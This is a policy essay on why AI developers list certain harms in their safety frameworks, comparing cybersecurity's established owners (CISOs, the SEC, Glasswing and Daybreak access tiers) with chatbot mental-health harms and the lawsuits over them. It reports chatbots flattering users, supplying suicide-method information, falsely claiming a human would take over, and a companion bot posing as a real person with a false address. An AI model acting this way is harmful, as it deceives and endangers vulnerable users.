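The connection is still weak. OpenAI didn't mention the cuts, and there is no sign that either office helped get persuasion onto the list in 2023. OpenAI also stopped tracking nuclear risks in the same revision, even though those risks still had strong owners. A company simplifying its list according to new criteria could have made both changes even without the cuts.

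The next additions have a clearer link to an owner. In July 2025, the European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. Google signed the code, and in September Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. OpenAI also signed the code, and included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Both companies used the regulator's term, "harmful manipulation", although OpenAI had previously used "persuasion".

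The California law doesn't name manipulation, and neither does Anthropic's description of the compliance framework it published under that law. These legal documents seem to closely follow the laws they were written for.

But OpenAI did the minimum for manipulation. It divides cyberattack, CBRN and loss of control into three tiers each but has no tiers for manipulation. Its description of manipulation focuses on influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. That would probably exclude a chatbot that slowly convinces one lonely user that strangers are following him, because the harm isn't part of a coordinated campaign.

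The governance framework also names the people who may propose changes to it, including the CISO, the general counsel, the chief compliance officer and the heads of the safety and preparedness teams. The CISO can therefore formally propose adding a security risk to the list. No doctor or head of user wellbeing is named, though the company's executive leadership can propose any change. OpenAI's CISO is responsible for OpenAI's own systems, and so is at best a weak substitute for the banks and power companies that hackers attack.

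### Voluntary lists and legal lists

The severity view fits the voluntary frameworks best, if severity includes how much AI adds to a danger. It explains why many frameworks list automated AI research even though that risk has no owner, why only one lists child sexual abuse material, which has an owner, and why nuclear weapons get low priority. Measurability matters less than the companies suggest, since Anthropic kept a threshold it could hardly define and OpenAI dropped a risk it had already tested for.

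The ownership view better explains the documents that companies write for regulators. Anthropic's voluntary policy omits cyberattack, but the one it wrote for regulators includes it. OpenAI's documents differ in the same way on manipulation. In both cases, the effective owner was a regulator with the power to require the developer to put something in writing. This supports a narrower claim than the original, which also covered owners such as a bank's CISO, although a bank can only ask a developer for help.

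The interest view is less helpful in explaining which risks companies list than its supporters would expect. It correctly predicts that companies leave mental health out of their frameworks, but so does the severity view. It doesn't explain well why they leave out child abuse material or include loss of control.

### Twelve companies, eight harms

The twelve frameworks are weaker evidence for these conclusions than they would be if the companies had written them independently. Williams and Freund say that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. OpenAI says its approach draws on METR's original proposal and on industry practice. If Anthropic listed biological weapons in 2023 for some accidental reason, ten other companies might have followed its example, and the count in the table would still be eleven.

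A standard statistical formula estimates how much this matters. If *n* companies' choices have an average correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent companies. Twelve companies would count as just under four independent ones if the correlation were 0.2, and just under two if it were 0.5. Nobody has measured the correlation, but the near-identical wording on biological weapons suggests that it is not small.

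Adding more companies would not help much in testing the effect of ownership, because ownership differs between harms but hardly at all between companies in the same country. Cyberattack, for example, has the same owners for Meta as for Microsoft. The test therefore has eight observations, one for each harm, however many frameworks there are. Changing one score, or counting biological and chemical weapons separately, could noticeably change the result.

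Changes over time are more informative, especially where a harm gained an owner while its severity stayed about the same. Manipulation is close to such a case. In July 2025 the European code gave a regulator a reason to ask about it, and within a year two large developers had added it to their safety frameworks. But models also became more persuasive during that year, and OpenAI could have followed Google DeepMind's example.

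## What established owners changed in the response to AI cyberattacks

When Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general release in 2026, it gave the model to selected defenders instead, although its framework did not require this. OpenAI later offered utilities and local governments $1 billion in subsidised help. Many of the people who received help held security posts that companies and governments had created over the previous thirty years. These efforts are therefore a good test of whether established owners change how AI companies respond to a danger.

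### How cybersecurity acquired its owners

Citicorp created the first chief information security officer (CISO) post after a theft in 1994, when hackers broke into the system its corporate customers used to move money. The bank noticed quickly and lost only $400,000 in the end, according to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*, a profile of the security manager Steve Katz. Citicorp kept quiet until the FBI tried to extradite a suspect from Britain. With the theft about to become public, the board told the chief executive to hire someone who could prevent another. Katz recalled, in ISC2's *First CISO Steve Katz Passes Away* (2023), that a recruiter offered him the CISO job, "the first time that title had ever been used".

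Katz's first task was to protect Citicorp's reputation. He visited its 20 biggest customers to explain what had happened, and the bank lost none of them. He then built a team of about 600 full-time and part-time staff. As the first CISO, Katz had a title, a duty and ample resources because a theft threatened the bank's business. Later CISOs have often had less power. Many report to the chief information officer, who can fire them and whose new systems they may have to oppose.

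The US government extended the idea from single companies to whole industries. President Bill Clinton's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998) called for "clear accountability" for protecting critical infrastructure. It gave each sector a lead agency, such as the Treasury for banking and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. A senior official at each agency would work with a counterpart from the industry.

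The directive also encouraged companies to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which collect reports of attacks and pass on warnings. The financial industry founded its centre in 1999, and FS-ISAC (2023) credits Katz with a pivotal role in creating it. But Clinton wanted participation to be voluntary, with regulation only where the market had clearly failed. A water company could therefore have an agency, an industry representative and a warning centre without any new legal duty to improve its defences.

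New York created such a duty for finance in 2017. The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Cybersecurity governance* (2017) requires every financial company it covers to designate a chief information security officer, who reports in writing to the company's governing body at least once a year. A company can hire an outside firm to fill the post, but the company must still "retain responsibility for compliance", according to the original wording reprinted in Proteus Cyber's *Chief Information Security Officer*.

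In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2023) adopted rules that gave investors more opportunity to question companies about cybersecurity. Public companies must now disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Each year they must also describe how the board oversees cyber risk and what expertise managers have in handling it. Anthropic published its first scaling policy two months after the SEC adopted these rules, so cybersecurity already had strong owners by then.

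Some of the affected companies think the SEC went too far. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* reported early in 2026 that the agency had not rolled back its incident rules. In April, five financial trade associations asked it to rescind both those rules and the annual disclosure requirement, in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). According to the legal website freewritings.law, they complained that the annual disclosure gives too much weight to one risk, because no other risk has its own requirement. Their complaint is good evidence that cybersecurity's accountability infrastructure had become unusual.

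### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its plans for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

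Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners. Most were large technology or security companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Apple and CrowdStrike, but they also included the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access to the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

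Anthropic reported in its first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by late May. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

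In June, Anthropic opened the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the new group included organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors that were poorly represented in the first group. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

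Over the following months, Anthropic gave more defenders access to the model's abilities while limiting what they could do with them. In August it added a successor, Mythos 5, to Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot instruct the model to write an attack, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security.

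In October it divided its programme for verified security professionals into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Default limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None for organisations | Two days |
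| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to find weaknesses, including writing the tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each application with the US government |

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI launched a similar programme, Daybreak, in May 2026 and split it into two tiers in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* (2026). Daybreak Blue supports ordinary defensive work with OpenAI's main models. Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work, such as simulating an attack on a client.

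On 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told 300 security leaders at the company's headquarters about a larger offer (Axios, *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*). OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes a commitment of $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support, which OpenAI wants recipients to use within six months. The offer prioritises water systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, small banks and other organisations with limited security resources.

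Much of the $1 billion is access to OpenAI's own products rather than a cash grant. That access probably costs the company less to supply than the value it puts on it. The offer still went well beyond publishing advice. OpenAI had already organized two meetings of utility companies. The companies at the second meeting came from 40 states and the District of Columbia and together served more than half of the US population.

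OpenAI also began a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a public-sector version of the centres that Clinton's directive encouraged. MS-ISAC sends warnings to thousands of organisations, including utilities, public hospitals and schools. The pilot gives an initial group of them access to Daybreak, training and help with repairs. A small town would struggle to negotiate with OpenAI alone, but the centre could eventually extend the scheme to many towns at once.

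### Telling the government first

In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no single software company could repair them.

Both companies told the US government before they told the public, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December, the government called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The companies made their own announcement three days later, withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They promised to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI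 speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reported that the companies had previously expected to make the move several years later.

Reporting to the government was useful because the government could tell network operators to switch standards without explaining how to break the old ones. The companies do not mention any law that required them to report their findings, so this case better supports the claim that a risk owner makes a response easier than the claim that a risk owner forces one.

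### What the owners made possible

A developer that wants to give a hacking tool only to defenders must distinguish them from attackers. Anthropic relies heavily on evidence that other institutions produce. For Red Team Access, a company's internal testing team must name its leader, and it can prove that the company has a security programme by submitting either a certificate under an international security standard or the cybersecurity section of the company's latest annual report. The SEC requires public companies to describe in that section how they manage cyber risk. Critical infrastructure operators must supply their listing in a sector registry, and testing firms can show that they belong to a recognised professional forum.

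Without these registries, certificates and reports, Anthropic would have had to investigate each organisation from scratch. But an independent researcher without a formal security post can still get Defense Access after proving their identity and describing their work, and running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify an organisation for the highest tier. Anthropic mainly checks whether applicants are trustworthy and competent, and accountability is only one sign of that.

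Owners also gave the companies somewhere to send warnings. By convention, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainer privately and publishes the details 90 days later or about 45 days after a patch appears, whichever comes first. Anthropic follows this convention. For flaws it can't yet describe publicly, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details. Outsiders can later use it to check that Anthropic hasn't altered its account.

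Because trustworthy recipients were available, Anthropic could give Mythos Preview to them alone instead of releasing it to everyone or withholding it entirely. Defenders could then use the model for months before attackers had anything similar. This head start was the main benefit of the restricted release, because in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within six to twelve months.

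The head start helps only if people fix the flaws the model finds. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of the flaws it reports in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws across 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, but Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 flaws, about one in eight. Some reports were recent, and others may have been mistaken, because Anthropic sent many without an outside check. The tally also leaves out the flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own code, so it doesn't measure how quickly those partners fixed them.

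By May, several open-source maintainers had already told Anthropic that they were severely overstretched, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. By contrast, over three weeks that spring, companies using Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws with a publicly available model. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the companies fixing their own code, while most open-source repairs depend on volunteers. The comparison is rough because the two groups were fixing different flaws, but it suggests that repairs go faster when the organisation that learns of a flaw also has the authority and staff to fix it.

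### Who would receive a biology model early?

A developer might one day build a model as good at finding biological dangers as Mythos Preview is at finding software flaws. Keeping its abilities from the public would be easier than deciding who should get the unrestricted version first, since the public version of Anthropic's Mythos models already passes some biology requests to an older model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

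Several kinds of organisation could each do part of the job. Companies that make synthetic DNA could use the model to test whether their screening catches dangerous orders. Public health agencies could plan how to detect an outbreak, and vaccine makers could begin work on a treatment. But none of them is responsible for a population's defences in the way that a CISO is responsible for a bank's.

Clinton's directive also gave public health a lead agency, the Department of Health and Human Services, with responsibility for prevention, disease surveillance and laboratories, so governments had not forgotten the sector. The directive suggested that the new cybersecurity centres might copy parts of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Vetting could start with the government approvals that laboratories need to work with dangerous pathogens, though these show only that a laboratory can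 handle a pathogen safely, not that it can protect the public.

The greater difficulty is that biological vulnerabilities are harder to fix than software flaws. When a model finds a flaw in a browser, the browser's developer can fix the code and send an update to millions of computers. But if a model found a way to make a virus evade immunity, a vaccine maker would have to design a vaccine, run trials, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. If the discovery leaked in the meantime, attackers could exploit it for much longer than most software flaws.

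A single, powerful biosecurity office would therefore not be enough to make a biological version of Glasswing work. It could decide who received the model and coordinate their efforts, but vaccines would still take longer to produce than software patches. Early access might help with screening DNA orders, however, where defenders control the system they are trying to improve.

### Customers, dual use and control of the code

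Security teams also buy AI products, so the companies had commercial reasons to help them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, once Anthropic's credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced. OpenAI lets security vendors and consultancies build its cyber models into what they sell. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the partners.

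Axios described selective access as a way for the companies to make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them from attackers. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security chiefs at large companies could press for help both as the people who had to answer for a breach and as valuable customers, and either role would have given Anthropic reason to listen.

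The commercial explanation fits the first group of partners, mostly large technology companies. It fits the donations to open-source projects less well, because volunteers have little money to spend. But Anthropic had another reason to help them, since much of its own infrastructure runs on their software. OpenAI's offer to poor utilities could be public-spirited, or it could be a long free trial for organisations that will later need to renew. Sales motives explain the cryptography disclosure least well, because the companies publicised a problem and withheld the knowledge a buyer would have valued most.

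Cyber tools are also unusually useful to defenders, who can use them to find and fix the same flaws that attackers would exploit. A developer can therefore reduce the danger its own model creates by giving defenders the tool first. This would be true even without CISOs, and it explains much of the contrast with biology, where attackers may gain more from a discovery than defenders do.

The order in which organisations received help suggests another explanation, which is control over widely used code. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners and none was a utility, although governments did most to create accountability for banks and utilities. Anthropic began with organisations that could protect many others by fixing a flaw once. It also sent thousands of bug reports to open-source volunteers because they could change the code, even though nobody can fine or dismiss a volunteer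 for ignoring a report.

A risk owner needs authority and accountability, and authority seems to have mattered more in deciding who got help first. Accountability mattered more when the companies extended that help to others, because annual reports, sector registries and sharing centres made suitable defenders easier to find and check. Without these institutions, the companies would probably still have helped some defenders, but reaching thousands of organisations within a few months would have been much harder.

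Even strong owners had little power over the developers. Anthropic decides most applications for access itself, and can narrow or withdraw an organisation's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Organisations it refuses can reapply after seven days. A bank's CISO may have to explain a breach to the board, regulators and investors, but still needs an AI company's permission to use the best available defence.

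### Utilities with duties but little money

Many utilities lack the means to meet their responsibilities. Axios noted that critical infrastructure organisations have long lacked the money, staff and time to improve their defences. The manager of a small water system may have a clear duty to keep it running and face angry residents and officials if it fails, but have nobody who can review the code in its control equipment.

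The ownership view predicts that such weak owners will get less help. The timing partly supports this. Big software companies received Mythos Preview in April, utilities joined in June, and OpenAI made its large offer in September. But that offer counts against the prediction. Its stated value was ten times that of Anthropic's original credits, and OpenAI directed it at organisations with few resources, so the utilities' weakness had become a reason to help them.

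Attacks also helped prompt the response, as one had at Citicorp. After hackers targeted water systems in the United States, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical assistance. According to OpenAI, the teams that used this support checked their code, developed patches and confirmed that the patches worked, all without interrupting the water supply.

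Subsidised access does not provide the staff to do this work everywhere. Axios pointed out that many utilities need more people who understand both digital attacks and the physical equipment they protect. CyberScoop reported that the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, all security organisations, had warned that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" as attackers used AI to exploit flaws faster than anyone could patch them. A utility that learns of a hundred new flaws but can fix only ten knows more about its weaknesses, but it may also have more to explain if an attacker uses one of the other ninety.

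Comparing power companies with water utilities could help separate the effect of legal duty from the other explanations. Companies that run the American high-voltage grid must meet cybersecurity standards, while most water utilities face weaker requirements. If legal duty attracts help, power companies should have received more help than water utilities of similar size and wealth. Anthropic and OpenAI mention the two sectors together in their announcements, so testing this prediction would require their records of who applied, who got access and how much each organisation used.

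## Can lawsuits and regulators create an owner for harms to users?

Cybersecurity had owners before AI companies wrote their first frameworks, but harm to users in mental distress had almost none. Since 2024, bereaved parents, state officials and legislators have tried to hold someone accountable for it. Their efforts are the closest thing to an experiment on the ownership view, because they try to create an owner for a harm that lacked one.

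### How many users are in distress

The best figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The table gives its estimates of how common three kinds of distress are and two measures of how much a new version of GPT-5 improved ChatGPT's replies. Clinicians compared the new version with an older model, GPT-4o, and an automated test compared it with the previous version of GPT-5.

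| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in undesired replies, judged by clinicians | Acceptable replies in the automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

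ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07 per cent was about 560,000 people and 0.15 per cent about 1.2 million. Some people belong in more than one row.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each condition, asked outside clinicians to review them, and looked for those signs in real conversations. It warns that when signs are this rare, small changes in method can greatly alter the totals. Suppose that 700 users in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so the estimate would be more than double the true number. These error rates are invented because OpenAI gave none for its detector.

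The estimates could also be too low. The suicide figure counts users who speak explicitly about planning or intent, and many suicidal people hide their intent. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* cites a literature review in which about half of those who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the week or month before. The measures of improvement are uncertain too. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the tests, so the scores don't reflect ordinary use, and the clinicians who rated replies agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

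OpenAI does not seem to have published a second set of estimates. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new percentages. Outsiders, who lack the conversation records, have mostly studied how models reply to simulated users.

### Distress among users and harm from the product

These percentages don't measure harm that ChatGPT caused. Any service with 800 million users will have many who were already ill, and some people will turn to a chatbot because they are ill. A commenter quoted in the blog post *AI Craziness* points out that about 50,000 people die by suicide each year in the United States alone, and is surprised that more cases involving chatbots haven't become public.

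About 15 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If 100 million Americans used a chatbot that had no effect on suicide, about 15,000 of them would still die that way each year, and some would leave behind conversations with it about suicide. If the chatbot raised the risk by 5 per cent, it would cause about 750 extra deaths a year, which could easily pass for ordinary variation in the national total. If it lowered the risk by 5 per cent, perhaps by keeping lonely people company, the 750 lives saved would be just as hard to detect, and no lawsuit would be brought over them.

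Researchers could separate these possibilities by comparing similar people who used different versions of a model. OpenAI is in the best position to do this because it changes its models often and holds the records, but it would need to learn what happened to people after their conversations ended.

A court has to decide whether a chatbot harmed one particular person, and it can read their conversations. In the best-known case, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT gave their 16-year-old son Adam information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI replies that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he also got information elsewhere, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Much of both accounts could be true, since a product can make things worse for someone already at risk.

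### Why a weapons request ends in refusal and a suicidal conversation continues

*The Other Half of AI Safety*, an essay from May 2026, contrasts how chatbots handle two kinds of danger. The model refuses if a user asks for help with a mass-casualty weapon, but if a user talks about suicide, it offers a hotline number and the conversation continues. The essay argues that companies set an absolute limit for the first danger but treat the second as something to manage.

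The description is broadly accurate. OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* that it trains ChatGPT to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. One model reply that OpenAI published in October 2025 gives a user with frightening delusions the 988 number and then invites the user to keep talking.

But the contrast is partly between refusing a request and ending a conversation. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT not to comply when someone wants to hurt themselves, and automatic filters block replies that break this rule. A user who asks about a weapon can also usually go on to talk about something else. The Raines' complaint is consistent with this distinction. They allege that ChatGPT supplied information it should have withheld, which would be a failure of refusal. They also allege that OpenAI had removed a protection that automatically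 ended conversations about suicide, and on that point their complaint and the essay agree.

Many clinicians would object to ending the conversation. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* examines 829 chatbot replies to simulated users. Annotators checked each reply for five things that clinical practice standards recommend: naming the risk, expressing empathy, encouraging the person to seek help, giving a specific resource, and inviting them to keep talking. The model invited users to keep talking in only 14 per cent of replies, and was about one-sixth as likely to do so at the seventh turn as at the first. Judd, Vaz and colleagues, from UL Research Institutes and Sentio University, want such evidence to guide how models respond to suicide risk.

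The Sentio study counted invitations and did not follow real people, so it doesn't show whether users do better when a chatbot encourages them to continue. Still, some vulnerable people have described a chatbot's refusal as a kind of abandonment, and someone it turns away at night may have nobody else awake to talk to. Refusing these users therefore carries a risk that is absent when a chatbot refuses a would-be poisoner.

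A more serious gap is that, for most users, no human ever joins the conversation. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a 29-year-old woman who asked ChatGPT for help with her suicide note. ChatGPT did not encourage her to die, but it also did not tell anyone she was in danger. The law would have required a human therapist to report the danger. *AI Craziness* describes a case where ChatGPT repeatedly told a user that a human would take over, then admitted when asked that it could not arrange this. Draft Chinese rules published in December 2025 would require a human to take over when a user explicitly speaks of suicide.

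A handover on that scale would be expensive. If 1.2 million users a week needed attention and one trained reviewer could handle 50 a day, OpenAI would need almost 5,000 reviewers working five days a week. Many of the alarms would be false, and some users would stop confiding in a chatbot that might alert a stranger. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with outside groups, identified six types of response that companies are trying, from hotline referrals to calming exercises. It found that the companies were struggling with long conversations, privacy and checking users' ages.

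### What the pressure produced

The first prominent lawsuit was against Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters. Megan Garcia sued after her son, Sewell Setzer III, became attached to one of the characters and died by suicide at 14. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the case then settled before the court decided whether the company was liable.

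OpenAI has also acted without a lawsuit. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users complained that the model had become absurdly flattering, which embarrassed the company.

On 25 August, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies, warning that they would be held accountable if they knowingly harmed children. The Raines sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, the next day. That same day, OpenAI published an account of its safeguards and promised parental controls, which it introduced in September. OpenAI did not describe this to Axios readers as a change of course, and said that work on recognising distress had already begun. The lawsuit may therefore have affected when OpenAI acted more than what it planned to do.

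In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, ordered seven companies to explain how they handle the risks of companion chatbots. It used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The commissioners voted 3–0 for the study, and one, Mark Meador, wrote that chatbots are "products like any other" and that their makers must obey consumer law. Nine months later, the FTC had still not published its report. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the report could give legislators evidence in a debate that had relied on anecdotes, and signalled that enforcement would begin cautiously.

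California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide, including referral to a crisis service. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must tell them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a human. People injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual count of their crisis referrals. This will give a public office regular figures from the companies for the first time, although the figures will not show what happened to the users who were referred.

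The companies made several of their largest changes that month. OpenAI set up an expert council on wellbeing, published its distress figures and added new mental health tests. Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, the main attraction of its product. The lawsuits, the FTC's orders and the new law all arrived within ten weeks, so nobody outside the companies can say which mattered most.

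Seven more complaints followed in November 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides and psychological injuries, and that OpenAI had rushed the release of GPT-4o and cut short its safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025). By February 2026, a California court had combined twelve cases into one proceeding. The motion that led to the order, summarised in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), describes eight of them. Five of those eight concerned deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

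Parental controls could have helped at most two of those five. Legislators have also paid more attention to children than to adults, which is why two US senators, Scott and Gillibrand (2026), asked the FTC in *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots* to examine the risks to older people. The senators gave the example of a man named Wongbandue, who had trouble concentrating after a stroke. An AI companion assured him that it was a real person and gave him a false address where they could meet.

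OpenAI's main new protection for adults is the trusted contact, a friend or relative whom the user nominates in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes the process. The contact has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, and if they agree the risk is serious, the contact gets a brief message with few details. This brings in another person, but only for users who planned ahead and had somebody to nominate, and the most isolated users are the least likely to meet either condition.

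Courts have occasionally acted quickly. In April 2026, a woman asked a California judge for protection from her former boyfriend, who she said had used ChatGPT to harass her while it fed his delusions about her. Within a week of the lawsuit, the judge had ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked temporarily, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account the day before she sued. Deciding how a model should talk to everyone is much harder than giving an order about one account, and the coordinated cases have moved far more slowly.

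The lawsuits have also spread across several courts. After Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself, one lawsuit in state court concerned her death and another in federal court concerned his. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to pause the federal case while the state case went ahead, so both courts may examine Soelberg's use of ChatGPT.

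The largest group of government lawsuits came in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe separate but coordinated complaints from the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims. The same week, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more private lawsuits. Tech Justice Law (2026) says one concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

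The attorneys general have some reason for confidence. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that in March 2026, juries and courts in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors. Meta settled with many states in August. But no court appears to have reached a final judgment on whether ChatGPT caused a user's death or breakdown.

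### Whether the harm now has an owner

The harm comes closest to meeting the fourth test of ownership, exposure to sanction. OpenAI must now defend itself before judges and state officials who can question it and order it to pay. It also gets bad publicity long before any judgment, which probably explains why it announced changes within days of the Raines' lawsuit.

It does much worse on the first test, because outsiders still can't identify an office below the chief executive that is responsible for distressed users. The Raines sued Altman personally. Altman's December 2025 advertisement for a head of preparedness mentioned models' effects on mental health alongside their skill at hacking, but OpenAI did not add mental health to the framework that this person would run. The expert council has named members, but they are only advisers who can't order a change to a model and don't have to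 explain a death to anyone.

The duty is growing, though its extent is uncertain. California's law creates specific obligations, but a company could meet most of them with a written procedure, a hotline message and a timer. The private lawsuits seek a broader duty to design a safe product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that OpenAI contests this by calling ChatGPT a service, because the strictest liability rules apply to products. The state lawsuits mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety. If they succeed on that ground alone, OpenAI could comply partly by claiming less about ChatGPT's safety.

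OpenAI has plenty of expertise to draw on, but authority is scarcer. More than 170 clinicians, from a network of nearly 300 who have practised in 60 countries, helped with the 2025 changes by writing ideal replies, rating the models' answers and advising on the approach. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's non-profit parent can halt the release of a model, a power that Delaware's attorney general secured when the company restructured in October 2025. There is no public sign that the committee has used this power because of harm to users' mental health.

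So far, outside pressure has made the company as a whole accountable without creating a risk owner inside it. A general counsel who fears the next lawsuit has good reason to add warnings and parental controls, because these are easy to show to a judge. An executive responsible for reducing breakdowns among users might instead spend the money on making the model less sycophantic, which is harder to demonstrate in court.

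Sanctions can also destroy the organisation that is supposed to answer for the harm. Character.AI, which investors once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported. It had faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors, though it is unclear how far these contributed to its failure. In early December the company announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for its platform and that the service would keep running. Buyers in such bankruptcy sales can often leave the old company's debts and lawsuits behind. If that happens here, the chatbots could stay in service after the company that was answerable for them is gone.

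### A tested risk without a threshold

Mental health is closer to being a listed risk than it was in 2023. OpenAI's standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and in October 2025 the company promised to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the tests for future models. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes one new test, which checks whether a model's replies break OpenAI's policies when a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

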